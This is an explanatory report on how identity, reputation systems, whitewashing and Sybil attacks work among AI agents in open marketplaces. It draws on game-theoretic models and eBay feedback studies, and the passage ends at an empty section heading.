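# Identity, Reputation and Sybil Attacks among AI Agents in Open Systems

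## Identity and reputation among agents that do not know each other

An AI agent is a software system that acts towards others on someone's behalf. Today it usually has a large language model at its core. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (a web request, a payment, a message to another agent), and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who has to answer for what it does.

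If two agents belong to the same company, or to companies with a contract between them, each side can find out who operates the other. In an open system they may not be able to, because anyone can join without approval and leave at will. Examples include the public web and marketplaces where any program with a payment key can offer its services. Agents that meet in these systems have often never dealt with each other before and may never do so again. Each has to decide whether to trust the other based on its identity (who or what it is) and its reputation (how it has behaved so far). Online marketplaces and file-sharing networks faced the problems of establishing both decades ago.

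Most agents in commercial use do not yet interact with agents they do not know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation runs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept a common set of rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. In "open environments", there is no central authority, and agents distrust each other by default.

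Interviews with a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups provide a snapshot of mid-2026 rather than a survey. The two main kinds of agent were internal assistants whose output staff or software can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow task and strict limits. Companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The exceptions are mostly outside corporate control. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in January 2026, can check its user in to a flight or argue with a customer-service system without any list of approved counterparties. In the same month, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. In blockchain markets, where no operator admits or rejects anyone, choosing an unknown service provider is already a core challenge, according to *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues,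 2026).

### What a record can do

Suppose a small publisher's agent needs a technical manual translated into Finnish by the evening. A public directory lists forty translation agents. The publisher's agent knows none of them, and they all describe themselves as excellent. Checking a translation properly takes nearly as much work as making one, so the publisher's agent cannot try a few and compare the results.

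Each translation agent appears under an identifier, which is the name, account or cryptographic key by which others know it. Some also present a credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of an identifier. For example, a translators' association might sign a statement that the agent using a particular key passed its Finnish test in May. Anyone can check the signature, but a valid signature proves only that the association made the statement. Some identifiers also come with a history, such as 300 jobs and 290 satisfied customers. Reputation is what others infer from this history about how the agent will behave. Without a lasting identity, as *Synergy* (2026) puts it, every interaction starts from zero, and a buyer can rely only on what agents claim about themselves.

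The history helps the publisher in two ways, which rest on different conditions. First, it helps the publisher predict how the agent will perform. An agent that did well 290 times will probably do well again, even if nobody on the agent's side cares about reputation, much as a buyer can learn from a tyre's test results. This inference requires only that whatever did the earlier jobs will also do the next one.

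Reputation also deters cheating, because an agent that is caught can lose future business. Suppose a translation job pays $10 and careful work costs $8 in computing and checking, so an honest agent earns $2. An agent that returns unchecked output at almost no cost earns about $10, or $8 more. If the fraud is discovered and drives customers away, the agent loses $2 of honest profit on each future job. Cheating is therefore more profitable only if the agent expected fewer than four further jobs.

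Reputation fails to deter fraud when the future business a seller stands to lose is small compared with what it can gain by cheating. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) lists several forms of this failure. In a "sudden exit", a seller that no longer needs its reputation commits a last round of fraud and leaves. Where ratings ignore the value of a deal, a seller can build its reputation on small deals and then cheat on a large one. If each job is worth $2, the seller would have to lose 400 jobs to offset the gain from a single $800 fraud. Delays in reporting also help a dishonest seller, which can keep cheating until the news reaches other buyers.

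Unlike prediction, deterrence works only if the loss from a damaged reputation falls on whoever decides between careful and careless work. Often that is the principal, who picks a cheap model or skips the checking step, and then it doesn't matter whether the software itself has any stake in its reputation.

### Whitewashing and Sybil attacks

All of this assumes that a record stays with the party that earned it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that identities are essentially free in an open network where an identity is just a public key. This makes two distinct abuses possible.

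Whitewashing means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a fresh one. The translation agent that took its extra $8 can generate a new key and list itself in the directory again as a beginner. If customers hire beginners as readily as anyone else, the agent loses no work because of the fraud, and the deterrent described above fails. Customers can protect themselves by treating every newcomer with suspicion, but this also penalizes honest newcomers.

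Reid and colleagues define a Sybil attack as a single party presenting itself as many ostensibly independent counterparties. Each of these identities is called a Sybil. In their example, one controller runs four identities, and A, B and C report good dealings with D, so a stranger who looks up D finds three apparently satisfied customers. A hundred Sybils can also flood a competitor with complaints, drown out a true warning, or create a false majority in any process that treats the number of agents as evidence. The harm comes from the pretence of independence, so a company that openly runs fifty translation agents under fifty names is not carrying out a Sybil attack.

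Whitewashing uses identifiers one after another to escape a bad record, while a Sybil attack uses several at the same time to fake a good record or a crowd. Authors do not always distinguish the two. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "Sybil attack" to cover evading punishment as well as amplifying influence, and Reid and colleagues do much the same in one passage. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A buyer who ignores praise from unknown raters removes most of the value of a Sybil attack but does not stop a whitewasher, who needs only the chance given to any newcomer. An entry fee affects both, but the whitewasher pays it once per fraud and the Sybil attacker once per invented party.

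Whitewashing and Sybil attacks can also be combined, which does more damage than either alone. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) reports simulations of markets in which dishonest buyers posted false ratings of sellers and various trust models tried to discount them. Two of the models, TRAVOS and Personalized, withstood each attack on its own. Both failed when the dishonest raters were in the majority and also changed identity after every rating, and none of the other models held up reliably. TRAVOS discounts a liar by comparing the liar's earlier ratings with the buyer's own experience, and a rater with only one rating leaves too little to compare.

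Both abuses already occur among AI agents. On Moltbook, a social network for them, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 human principals. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) documents Sybil feedback that inflates ratings in a live public register of agents.

### What an identifier refers to

With people, everybody knows what a name stands for. With an AI agent it may stand for any of several things:

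- **A running instance.** Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an instance roughly as one user's session with a system. On their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new one.
- **A configuration**, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt, set of tools and perhaps memory. This is what most people would have in mind when they speak of "the translation agent".
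- **The model**, which thousands of unrelated agents may share.
- **The deploying company**, which runs the system for its users.
- **The principal.**

A record can attach to one or more of these levels. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft tail numbers, which let an inspector find both the incidents involving a particular aircraft and information about others of its type. For an AI system, the record might cover incidents involving one instance, one user, the version from a certain date, or every version ever released.

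The instance that translates the manual may exist for only ten minutes, so a record of that instance alone would end before anyone could use it. A record of the whole model has plenty of data, but it mixes the careful translation agent with every careless one built on the same model. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of one system can behave quite differently because their users instruct them differently, an attacker has hijacked one, or one malfunctions.

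Human institutions can mostly ignore the question of what makes someone the same person, because a person cannot be in two places at once. Their body, memory and skills stay together, and the same person suffers if their reputation is ruined. Copying an AI agent can separate these things. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes the basic case, in which two copies can hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, though only one has the authority to continue as the original. Questioning an agent therefore cannot show whether it has that authority, and the proof has to come from outside the agent.

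The owner of the translation agent with 290 satisfied customers could make a thousand copies of it. If every copy inherits the agent's record, the owner has a thousand good reputations to exploit and discard one at a time. If no copy inherits it, an honest firm that wants to serve more customers has to start from nothing. Copying helps with prediction, since exact copies under the same instructions should perform much alike, flaws included. But it weakens deterrence, because no owner needs to protect the reputation of an instance that is easy to replace.

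In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that the law will need the thick kind too, because a principal may be abroad, unable to pay, or unable to watch everything an agent does. They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna never deters Betty, so a sanction has to single out Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, so a sanction has to affect both. The right unit therefore depends on whose interests are joined.

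Their case for thick identity depends on agents adjusting their own conduct in response to sanctions, which is more contestable than the point about the twins. A reputation system can still be somewhat useful if agents don't adjust. It can keep one record for the configuration, which better predicts the quality of the next translation, and another for the principal, who has money and future business to lose. But an owner can still change the configuration without changing the agent's name. Zhang and colleagues observe that the classical reputation systems for peer-to-peer networks assume fairly stable identities and make no provision for an owner who replaces an agent's code. A translation service that switches to a cheaper model still displays its 290 satisfied customers, although the old model did their translations.

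### When an honest agent fails

Even if every record were genuine and stayed with the agent it belongs to, honest agents would still collect bad marks. Reid and colleagues note that language-model agents are unreliable in several ways. They fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in the wording of a request and misstate how confident they are. Agents may also misunderstand each other. If one reads a field labelled "deadline" as the hour of delivery and the other reads it as the last hour for corrections, each will consider the other in breach. Noise is the common name for errors in acting, observing or reporting that make an honest agent look like a cheat.

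If customers shun any agent with one bad report, even a low error rate will eventually exclude practically all good agents. Suppose a translation agent gets 99 jobs in 100 right, and its failures are independent. Its chance of finishing 100 jobs without a failure is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of finishing 500 is below 1 per cent. Customers would therefore shun nearly two thirds of such agents within 100 jobs. An excluded honest agent has the same reason as a fraudster to return under a new name, so the rule encourages whitewashing.

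Agents can exploit customers' tolerance of occasional failures. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes the "on-off" attack, in which an agent mixes good and bad service so that its rating never falls far enough to matter. If customers tolerate failure in one job out of twenty, an agent that would otherwise fail at one in a hundred can cheat on about four more per hundred without exceeding that limit. Customers cannot distinguish this fraud from accidental failure using ratings alone.

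Errors in reporting also don't necessarily cancel out. Reid and colleagues warn that when language models summarise agents' reports about one another, the summaries tend to give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. A reputation system for agents would have to correct for that and also hold up when new identities are easy to create. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed system that did either.

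## Starting again under a new name: the model of cheap pseudonyms

Even where an agent can drop a bad record simply by taking a new name, reputation may still do some good, because a good record is worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation good records can sustain by themselves. They had in mind auction sites, game servers and support forums, where users could change their names with a few keystrokes, but their model doesn't require the players to be human.

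### The game

In each round, a large number of players are paired at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect (cheat) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating and lowers the partner's payoff by 2.

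At the end of each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and the same number of new players arrives. If α is 5 per cent, a player stays for 20 rounds on average. Players do not know in advance when they will leave, so they cannot plan to cheat in their last round. Everyone can look up the full history of any identifier, including whom it met and what both sides did. But before each round, any player may replace its identifier with a new one for free, and the others cannot tell that player from a genuine newcomer.

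The measure of success is the average payoff per player per round. It is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if everybody always defects.

With permanent names, a mild rule is enough to reach a payoff of 1. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but defect for one round against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 but loses 2 in the next round, so nobody wants to cheat as long as players are likely to stay for that round. With free names the same rule fails, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with it.

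### The limit on punishment

A harsher rule would not help. Let G be what a player with a good record can expect to earn from now on, N what a newcomer can expect, and c the price of a new identifier. A player caught cheating can keep its name and take the punishment, or it can start again and expect N − c. It will choose whichever is better, so it never ends up with less than N − c. The most that cheating can cost it is therefore

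G − (N − c), or (G − N) + c.

A lifetime boycott deters no better than a short one if a cheater would rather start again under a new name than sit out either. Cheating brings no net gain only when (G − N) + c is at least as large as the one-off gain. If names are free, c is zero and the whole deterrent must come from G − N, the gap between an established player and a newcomer. Honest newcomers are also treated worse because of that gap. Newcomer dues are the worse treatment or the fee that the holder of a new identifier must accept before others treat it as established.

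In a market with slightly different numbers, honest trade earns 1 a round, cheating earns an extra 2 once, and newcomers earn nothing for their first k rounds. A cheat who starts again gives up k rounds of honest earnings, so k must be at least 2 to deter cheating. If 5 per cent of the players are replaced each round, 5 per cent are in their first round and another 4.75 per cent (the 95 per cent of the previous intake who stayed) are in their second. When k is 2, nearly 10 per cent of players therefore earn nothing, even though nobody cheats in equilibrium, and their lost trade is the social cost of free names.

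This calculation ignores the chance that the cheat would have left anyway. With that included, two rounds of dues cost a cheat 0.95 + 0.90, or about 1.85, which is less than the 2 it gained. The market then needs three rounds, and about 14 per cent of its members are paying dues at any time. Dues also have to match the largest fraud available rather than the typical one. To deter the $800 fraud described earlier, a market would have to make every newcomer work 400 jobs without profit.

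Friedman and Resnick use a 1998 newspaper report to illustrate what distrust does to a community. A girl who said she was 15 had spent months in an online group for parents of premature babies, and her story turned out to be a fraud. The group of about 400 members then asked people for proof that they were such parents. Many members stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

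### Punishing everyone

The bound assumes that a cheat cannot affect a newcomer's prospects, N. A community could get round it by making N fall whenever anybody cheats. Suppose all players agree to defect forever after the first defection by anyone. A cheat then cannot escape punishment by taking a new name, because nobody cooperates any more. Under a milder rule, players distrust newcomers only in a round that follows an offence by an established player. In theory, nobody offends or pays dues under either rule, and the average payoff is 1 even with free names.

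Both rules depend on nobody ever making a mistake. Friedman and Resnick therefore add a small probability, ε, that a player does the opposite of what it intended. Someone may press the wrong key, or get disconnected while losing at backgammon and look like a bad sport. A few players who enjoy disruption would have much the same effect. Players also lose their identifiers by accident with the same probability, so the number of new names varies from round to round.

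Under the first rule, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Cooperation survives a mistake under the gentler rule, but newcomers are then rarely spared from paying dues. With 10,000 players and one mistake per thousand moves, about ten mistakes happen each round, and only about one round in 22,000 has none.

### Paying your dues

The convention Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" does survive errors. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans with clean records. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may defect. Whether veterans defect in a given round depends on a random signal that everyone sees, because defecting every time would be more than is needed to deter players from breaking the convention. If a player does break it, everyone defects against that player, whose best option is then to take a new name and pay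 its dues again.

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it alone. If α is 5 per cent and there are no errors, veterans have to defect against newcomers in about 54 per cent of rounds, the lowest frequency that removes the temptation to cheat. A newcomer then earns slightly less than 0 on average in its first round and a veteran slightly more than 1, a gap of 1.05. A veteran who cheats gains 1 now, but it has a 95 per cent chance of still being there in the next round, where it earns 1.05 less, so its expected loss is also 1. A newcomer that refuses to cooperate also gains 1 and faces the same expected loss, because it has to begin again.

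The average payoff under this convention is 1 − α/(2 − α), apart from small terms for errors and for the finite number of players. The loss relative to full cooperation is about 0.5 per cent when 1 per cent of players leave each round, 2.6 per cent when 5 per cent leave, and 11 per cent when 20 per cent leave. It is lower than in the market above partly because the temptation is 1 rather than 2, and partly because some of the dues go to another player. A newcomer whom a veteran exploits loses 2 compared with cooperation, but the veteran gains 1, so only half of the newcomer's loss is wasted.

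In practice, dues take many forms. At the time of the paper, new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices. When people arranged online to trade cards for the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to mail their card first and hope the other trader would send theirs.

The central theorem is that no other equilibrium does noticeably better. Take any average payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), however slightly. If errors are rare enough, and the population is large enough for errors to keep happening, no equilibrium reaches it. (The proof covers turnover below 30 per cent a round.)

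The proof first rules out collective punishment. In a large population with errors, one more defection hardly changes the total, and others cannot distinguish it from chance variation. The treatment of next round's newcomers therefore cannot depend much on whether a particular player cheated, which restores the bound. Veterans must on average earn enough more than newcomers to make starting again unattractive. The proof then finds the most efficient way to create that gap, which is a transfer from newcomers to veterans. Starting newcomers on small deals and raising the stakes slowly is common in practice but less efficient in the model, because the newcomers' loss benefits nobody.

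How much a penalty on newcomers harms a system depends heavily on turnover. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, using a different model of file-sharing networks. They found that penalizing all newcomers hurt performance significantly only when users came and went quickly.

### How far the theorem reaches

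Collective punishment can work without putting newcomers at a disadvantage if the group is small enough, and its error rate low enough, that most rounds pass without a mistake. A few dozen agents making simple, checkable exchanges might meet this condition, but a public marketplace would not.

Several other assumptions each tend to make cooperation easier to sustain in the model than in a real market. The history is complete and true, and Friedman and Resnick explicitly leave aside whether players report honestly. Each player uses one identifier at a time, so players can whitewash but cannot mount Sybil attacks. Nobody foresees their own departure, so nobody can plan to cheat just before leaving.

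The assumption that all players are equally able has the opposite effect, because it means a record does not help predict skill. If translation agents differ in skill, a good one that drops its record has to prove itself again. Customers would then prefer established agents even if nobody meant to punish newcomers, and this would account for some of the gap between G and N. How much depends on how fast a newcomer can demonstrate its skill, and it may be very little for work that customers can check at a glance.

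### Charging for names

Given the formula (G − N) + c, an obvious alternative is to raise c and treat newcomers well. In the market where cheating earns 2 extra, an entry fee of 2 can replace two rounds of dues (ignoring the chance of leaving), and newcomers can trade from the first day. Someone also receives the fee, whereas a long registration form takes the applicant's time and benefits nobody.

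However, a fee also keeps out honest people who want to stay only briefly. A player who expects to earn 20 over 20 rounds will pay a fee of 2, but someone who wants a single trade worth 1 will not. Friedman and Resnick consider paying the fees back to existing players, so that a typical player recovers its money over time. Players who stay only briefly would still lose money, and others might stay just to collect the payments.

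Differences in wealth cause more trouble. In Friedman and Resnick's example, no single entry fee both admits the poor and deters the rich from cheating. Players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. To outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, the fee has to be about 111, allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the player leaves before paying for a new name. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 in all, so would not pay that. A fee of 5 would admit the poor, but the rich could still cheat in every round and buy a new name each time. The same problem would arise among agents if a hobbyist and a well-funded fraud operation faced the same registration fee.

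A refundable deposit burdens an honest agent less than a fee does. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market where an agent puts up a stake in proportion to the business it handles and loses it for misconduct. A good reputation attracts larger jobs, which give the agent more to steal, but its stake grows too, so it also has more to lose. However, the stake makes honest operation more expensive, which can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. Deposits also require somebody to decide when misconduct has occurred, which is why Friedman and Resnick preferred plain fees to bonds.

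Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person an identifier that they can obtain only once in a given community. This restores full cooperation in the model, but it needs an intermediary that can tell people apart.

### Treating strangers as strangers have behaved

Fixed dues burden newcomers even when there are no whitewashers. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, tried to base the treatment of strangers on evidence. They modelled a file-sharing network in which every player requests one service and receives one request per round. Each service adds 7 to the recipient's payoff and subtracts 1 from the provider's, so full cooperation yields 6 per player per round. A computer that ignores a request looks the same as one that doesn't have the file, so players can't identify refusals and can count only services given and received.

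Under the policy, which Feldman and colleagues call "Stranger Adaptive", each player tracks the ratio of services strangers have provided to services strangers have consumed, and helps the next stranger with a probability equal to that ratio. To give older events less weight, the player stores only the ratio and assumes that the two totals add up to a constant, which was 10 in the simulations. After each interaction with a stranger, the player calculates the two totals from the ratio, adds one to the relevant total, and calculates the new ratio.

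Suppose the ratio starts at 1, which stands for five services provided and five consumed. If a stranger takes a service, the ratio falls to 5/6, and the next stranger has an 83 per cent chance of help. After five takers in a row the chance is 45 per cent, and after ten it is 24 per cent. If the next stranger provides a service, the chance rises to 36 per cent.

In the default set-up, 100 players interacted for 1,000 rounds. A third of them always helped, a third never did, and the rest reciprocated, helping others according to how much those others had given and taken. Players could switch to whichever strategy seemed to score best. To test the policies, Feldman and colleagues had the players who never helped change identity after every transaction, so that they always looked like newcomers.

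When the reciprocators helped every stranger, cooperation failed completely. Refusing every stranger worked only if all players could see a shared history and some unconditional helpers were present at the beginning. If each player knew only its own dealings, two reciprocators who refused each other at their first meeting had no way to start cooperating. With private histories, the adaptive policy did much better than refusal. With a shared history, it did about as well as refusal until turnover reached roughly 10 per cent of the population per round.

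These results do not contradict the theorem. If nearly all strangers are honest, a single whitewasher barely changes anyone's ratio and still profits. The policy responds only when whitewashers have become common, and it then turns away honest newcomers too. Its advantage is that the dues fall again when the whitewashers leave.

The simulations also tested a rather simple attack, in which the whitewashers never provided a service and every service had the same cost and value. In a market with jobs of different sizes, an attacker could raise the ratio by doing small favours under some new names and take something expensive under others. This would be easy if the ratio counted a $1 job and an $800 job equally.

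### When software opens the accounts

In 2001 a new name was nearly free, but a person still had to fill in the form, invent a password and keep track of the new identity. That effort acted as a small entry fee. Gatta and colleagues point out that in markets for AI agents, software can create, operate and coordinate the identities. The price c then falls to whatever the system charges. They also stress that starting again takes more than buying a name, since a new agent has to win back its customers. Automation does not by itself make customers return faster, but it lets one principal bring more names through the newcomer stage at once.

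Suppose an operator has enough customers for one job a round, in the market where honest work earns 1 and a fraud earns 2 extra. With a single name, it earns 3 in the round when it cheats and nothing in the next two, an average of 1, so it gains nothing by cheating. If it instead opens a new name every round, then at any moment two names are serving their dues and one is ready. The operator cheats under the ready name, discards it, and uses the next one in the following round, so it earns 3 every round.

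The dues have stopped working because they consisted only of waiting. A rule that accounts must be 30 days old delays an attacker's first fraud by 30 days but hardly slows it down after that. Dues work better when they impose a cost for each name. If every new name has to do two rounds of unpaid work at a cost of 1 a round, each fraud again costs 2 to prepare and the operator earns 1 again. Fees and deposits have the same effect because they are also charged for every name.

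Requiring unpaid work from newcomers deters operators from starting again under new names only if the work is actually done. If newcomers graduate by collecting good ratings, an operator can have its names rate each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* puts the median cost of posting a rating on one blockchain at $0.0027. Unless the market can tell which raters are independent, the operator's dues are then only the price of the ratings.

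The adaptive policy has a related weakness. One operator with thousands of fresh names may make up nearly all the strangers that anyone meets. The ratio then reflects that operator's conduct, and the policy treats honest newcomers the same way it treats the operator's names. An attacker could do this on purpose to keep new competitors out.

Honest users of AI agents also create more newcomers. If an owner replaces an agent's identifier after only ten jobs, α is 10 per cent and, by the theorem, the unavoidable loss is about 5 per cent of the value of full cooperation. If the identifier belongs to the owner and lasts for a thousand jobs, the loss falls to 0.05 per cent. Owners of short-lived agents therefore have their own reason to operate them under a longer-lived identifier.

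## eBay: what a seller's record is worth and when sellers abandon it

Friedman and Resnick's model implies that if sellers can easily change names, buyers must treat newcomers worse than established sellers, or nobody has a reason to protect a good record. The auction site eBay is a good place to check whether real buyers do this, because millions of strangers traded there, every rating was public, and a seller could register again under another name. The buyer normally paid first, so a dishonest seller could keep the money and send nothing, or send something worse than the listing promised.

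### How the ratings worked

After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. eBay showed a score on each of a member's listings, equal to the number of different users who had rated the member positively minus the number who had rated the member negatively. A buyer had to open the seller's profile and scroll to read the complaints. A new member started with a score of zero and had a sunglasses icon beside their name for the first 30 days. A seller who registered again also went back to zero, and Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, note that eBay imposed no other penalty unless it was pursuing fraud.

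When eBay's feedback system opened in 1996, any member could rate any other. From around 2000, only the two parties to a sale could do so, which made praise harder to fake because an operator's Sybils had to complete sales with one another first. In 2005 eBay also stopped counting ratings from users who left the site soon after giving them.

Members could still build a good score cheaply, because eBay gave ratings earned as a buyer the same weight as ratings earned as a seller. A member could buy a hundred trinkets, pay promptly, and start selling with a score near 100. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, call this buying a reputation, and their eBay data were broadly consistent with sellers doing it.

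### One dealer, eight names

Established sellers may get better prices because they take better photographs or answer emails faster. To isolate the effect of the record, Resnick and colleagues had a co-author, John Swanson, sell similar goods under different names. Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. For each pair, he chose at random which lot to sell under his usual name and which under a new one. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart with the same starting price and shipping cost. Each new account had its own email address and page layout, and no bidder wrote to say they had noticed anything.

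Excluding two pairs that Resnick and colleagues discarded because of a pricing error, the established account sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 per cent. At least one lot went unsold in more than half of the pairs, so the researchers had to estimate the price difference from incomplete data. They estimated that buyers would pay the established account 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. There probably was a premium, but its size is quite uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 19 per cent, and treating lots with only one bidder differently raises the estimate to nearly 20 per cent.

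Some of the premium may also have come from Swanson's old customers. People who had rated his established account before the experiment made up 24 per cent of bidders on that account's lots and 11 per cent on the new accounts' lots, counting each bidder once per lot. They may have trusted him because they had bought from him before, an advantage that a seller dealing only with strangers would not have.

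An 8 per cent difference in price can make a large difference to profit. If a dealer clears $3 on a $15 lot under a new name, an extra $1.20 raises the profit by 40 per cent. Whether this is enough to deter fraud depends on how much a seller can steal at once. A dealer who keeps the buyer's $15 and doesn't ship the cards gains $12 beyond the honest profit, as much as the premium on ten sales. If the dealer does this in twenty auctions before the first complaint appears, the gain is $240, as much as the premium on 200 sales. Resnick and colleagues did not have the data to say whether the premium was large enough to make honesty more profitable than fraud, or how long a newcomer has to wait for it. By the end of the twelve weeks the new accounts had up to 17 positive ratings each, and this had made no measurable difference to their prices.

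A smaller experiment tested the effect of complaints. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods did not match the description. Swanson then offered 35 more pairs of lots, one of each pair from an account with complaints and the other from an account without. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and prices did not differ measurably either.

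Buyers who ignored these complaints missed useful evidence. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints later got a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 per cent of sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for similar sellers with one previous complaint. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which one complaint barely changes. However, the sample was small and the complaints were not very convincing. They gave no details and came from accounts with no ratings of their own, and one seller's two complaints appeared within a minute of each other.

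### After the first complaint

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), the published version of the 2004 paper, Cabral and Hortacsu followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would reach about 163 without the negative rating and fall to about 43 with it.

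This result looks inconsistent with the postcard experiment because the two studies measured different things. In the experiment, Resnick and colleagues assigned the complaints themselves, so nothing else about the seller changed. In the panel, a seller whose service was getting worse, or who was losing interest in the business, might have received a complaint and lost sales for that same reason. The panel therefore probably overstates how much buyers react to the rating itself, and the experiment was too small to detect a moderate reaction.

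Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage to sales. One explanation is that a seller who already has a negative rating has less to protect and so takes less care. Another is that buyers complain more readily about a seller whom someone else has already criticised. The first explanation would be a problem for a reputation system that relies on deterrence, because a single complaint, even an undeserved one, could make the next more likely.

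Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This would fit sellers who have decided to quit and stop shipping properly, as in the "sudden exit" described earlier. But sellers who fall ill or run out of money could also disappoint customers and then leave, without having planned any fraud.

None of this proves whitewashing. The 2004 version of the paper says that sellers with bad records are more likely to leave and "possibly re-enter under a new identity", but this follows from its model. In the rating histories, a seller who quit looks the same as one who opened another account the next day. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to link accounts to people, for example through payment details.

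### Why most records looked perfect

A buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for retaliation in about 700,000 eBay sales from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left bad ratings, the seller rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers who returned a bad rating typically did so within about 18 hours, whereas they took three days to respond to a good one.

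The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did, which suggests that sellers retaliate. Bad sales may also make the two ratings similar by leaving both sides unhappy, but if that were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter much who rates first.

The threat mattered to buyers partly because many of them also sold, and one score combined their ratings in both roles. Dissatisfied buyers could avoid the risk by leaving no feedback. Of roughly 740,000 users with at least one rating, 67 per cent had a perfect record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 per cent of sales, but Resnick and colleagues put the share of negative ratings for sellers at about 1 per cent.

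Such inflated ratings can still be informative, because a buyer who knows that most unhappy customers stay silent can give more weight to the few who complain. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) combines eBay data with a survey and a model of how buyers learn, and estimates that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type correctly with more than 95 per cent probability. That would help buyers judge sellers who keep their names, but a whitewasher can abandon an account well before 25 sales.

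### Trading away a complaint

In 2004 eBay introduced mutual feedback withdrawal, which let a buyer and seller agree to cancel their ratings of each other. According to O'Reilly's *Remove Unwanted Feedback*, the written comments stayed in both profiles, but the ratings no longer affected the scores. This gave a seller who had made a mistake a reason to put it right.

Withdrawal gave sellers a second use for retaliation. A 2007 article advised sellers who received a negative rating to leave one in return before telephoning the buyer, because it would give them "leverage in further negotiations". The seller could then offer to cancel both ratings without giving a refund. If the buyer agreed, the score shown to future buyers would leave out the failed sale.

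Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, used about 570,000 sales from June 2007 to check whether retaliation helped sellers get negative ratings withdrawn. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for withdrawal in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 16 per cent for sellers who left no rating. But the retaliating sellers' requests succeeded less often. Perhaps these sellers were worse at dealing with people, or the retaliation made buyers too angry to settle. The field data can't distinguish between these explanations or show how many buyers kept quiet because they expected retaliation.

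A laboratory market with 248 participants gave clearer evidence of harm. In each round, a buyer could pay the seller 100 units or keep the money, while the seller chose the quality of the goods. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit and was worth 3 to the buyer. The buyer and seller then rated each other and could provide any money or quality they had withheld. In some sessions they could also agree to turn negative ratings into positive ones.

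With the option to withdraw ratings, buyers paid in 57 per cent of trades instead of 80 per cent, and average quality before sellers made up for any shortfall fell from 43 to 33 per cent. Participants also began to leave undeserved negative ratings so they could bargain over withdrawing them. Buyers who had paid got a positive rating 76 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent. When only buyers could leave ratings and payment was automatic, the option to withdraw ratings had no significant effect on quality.

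### The 2008 reform

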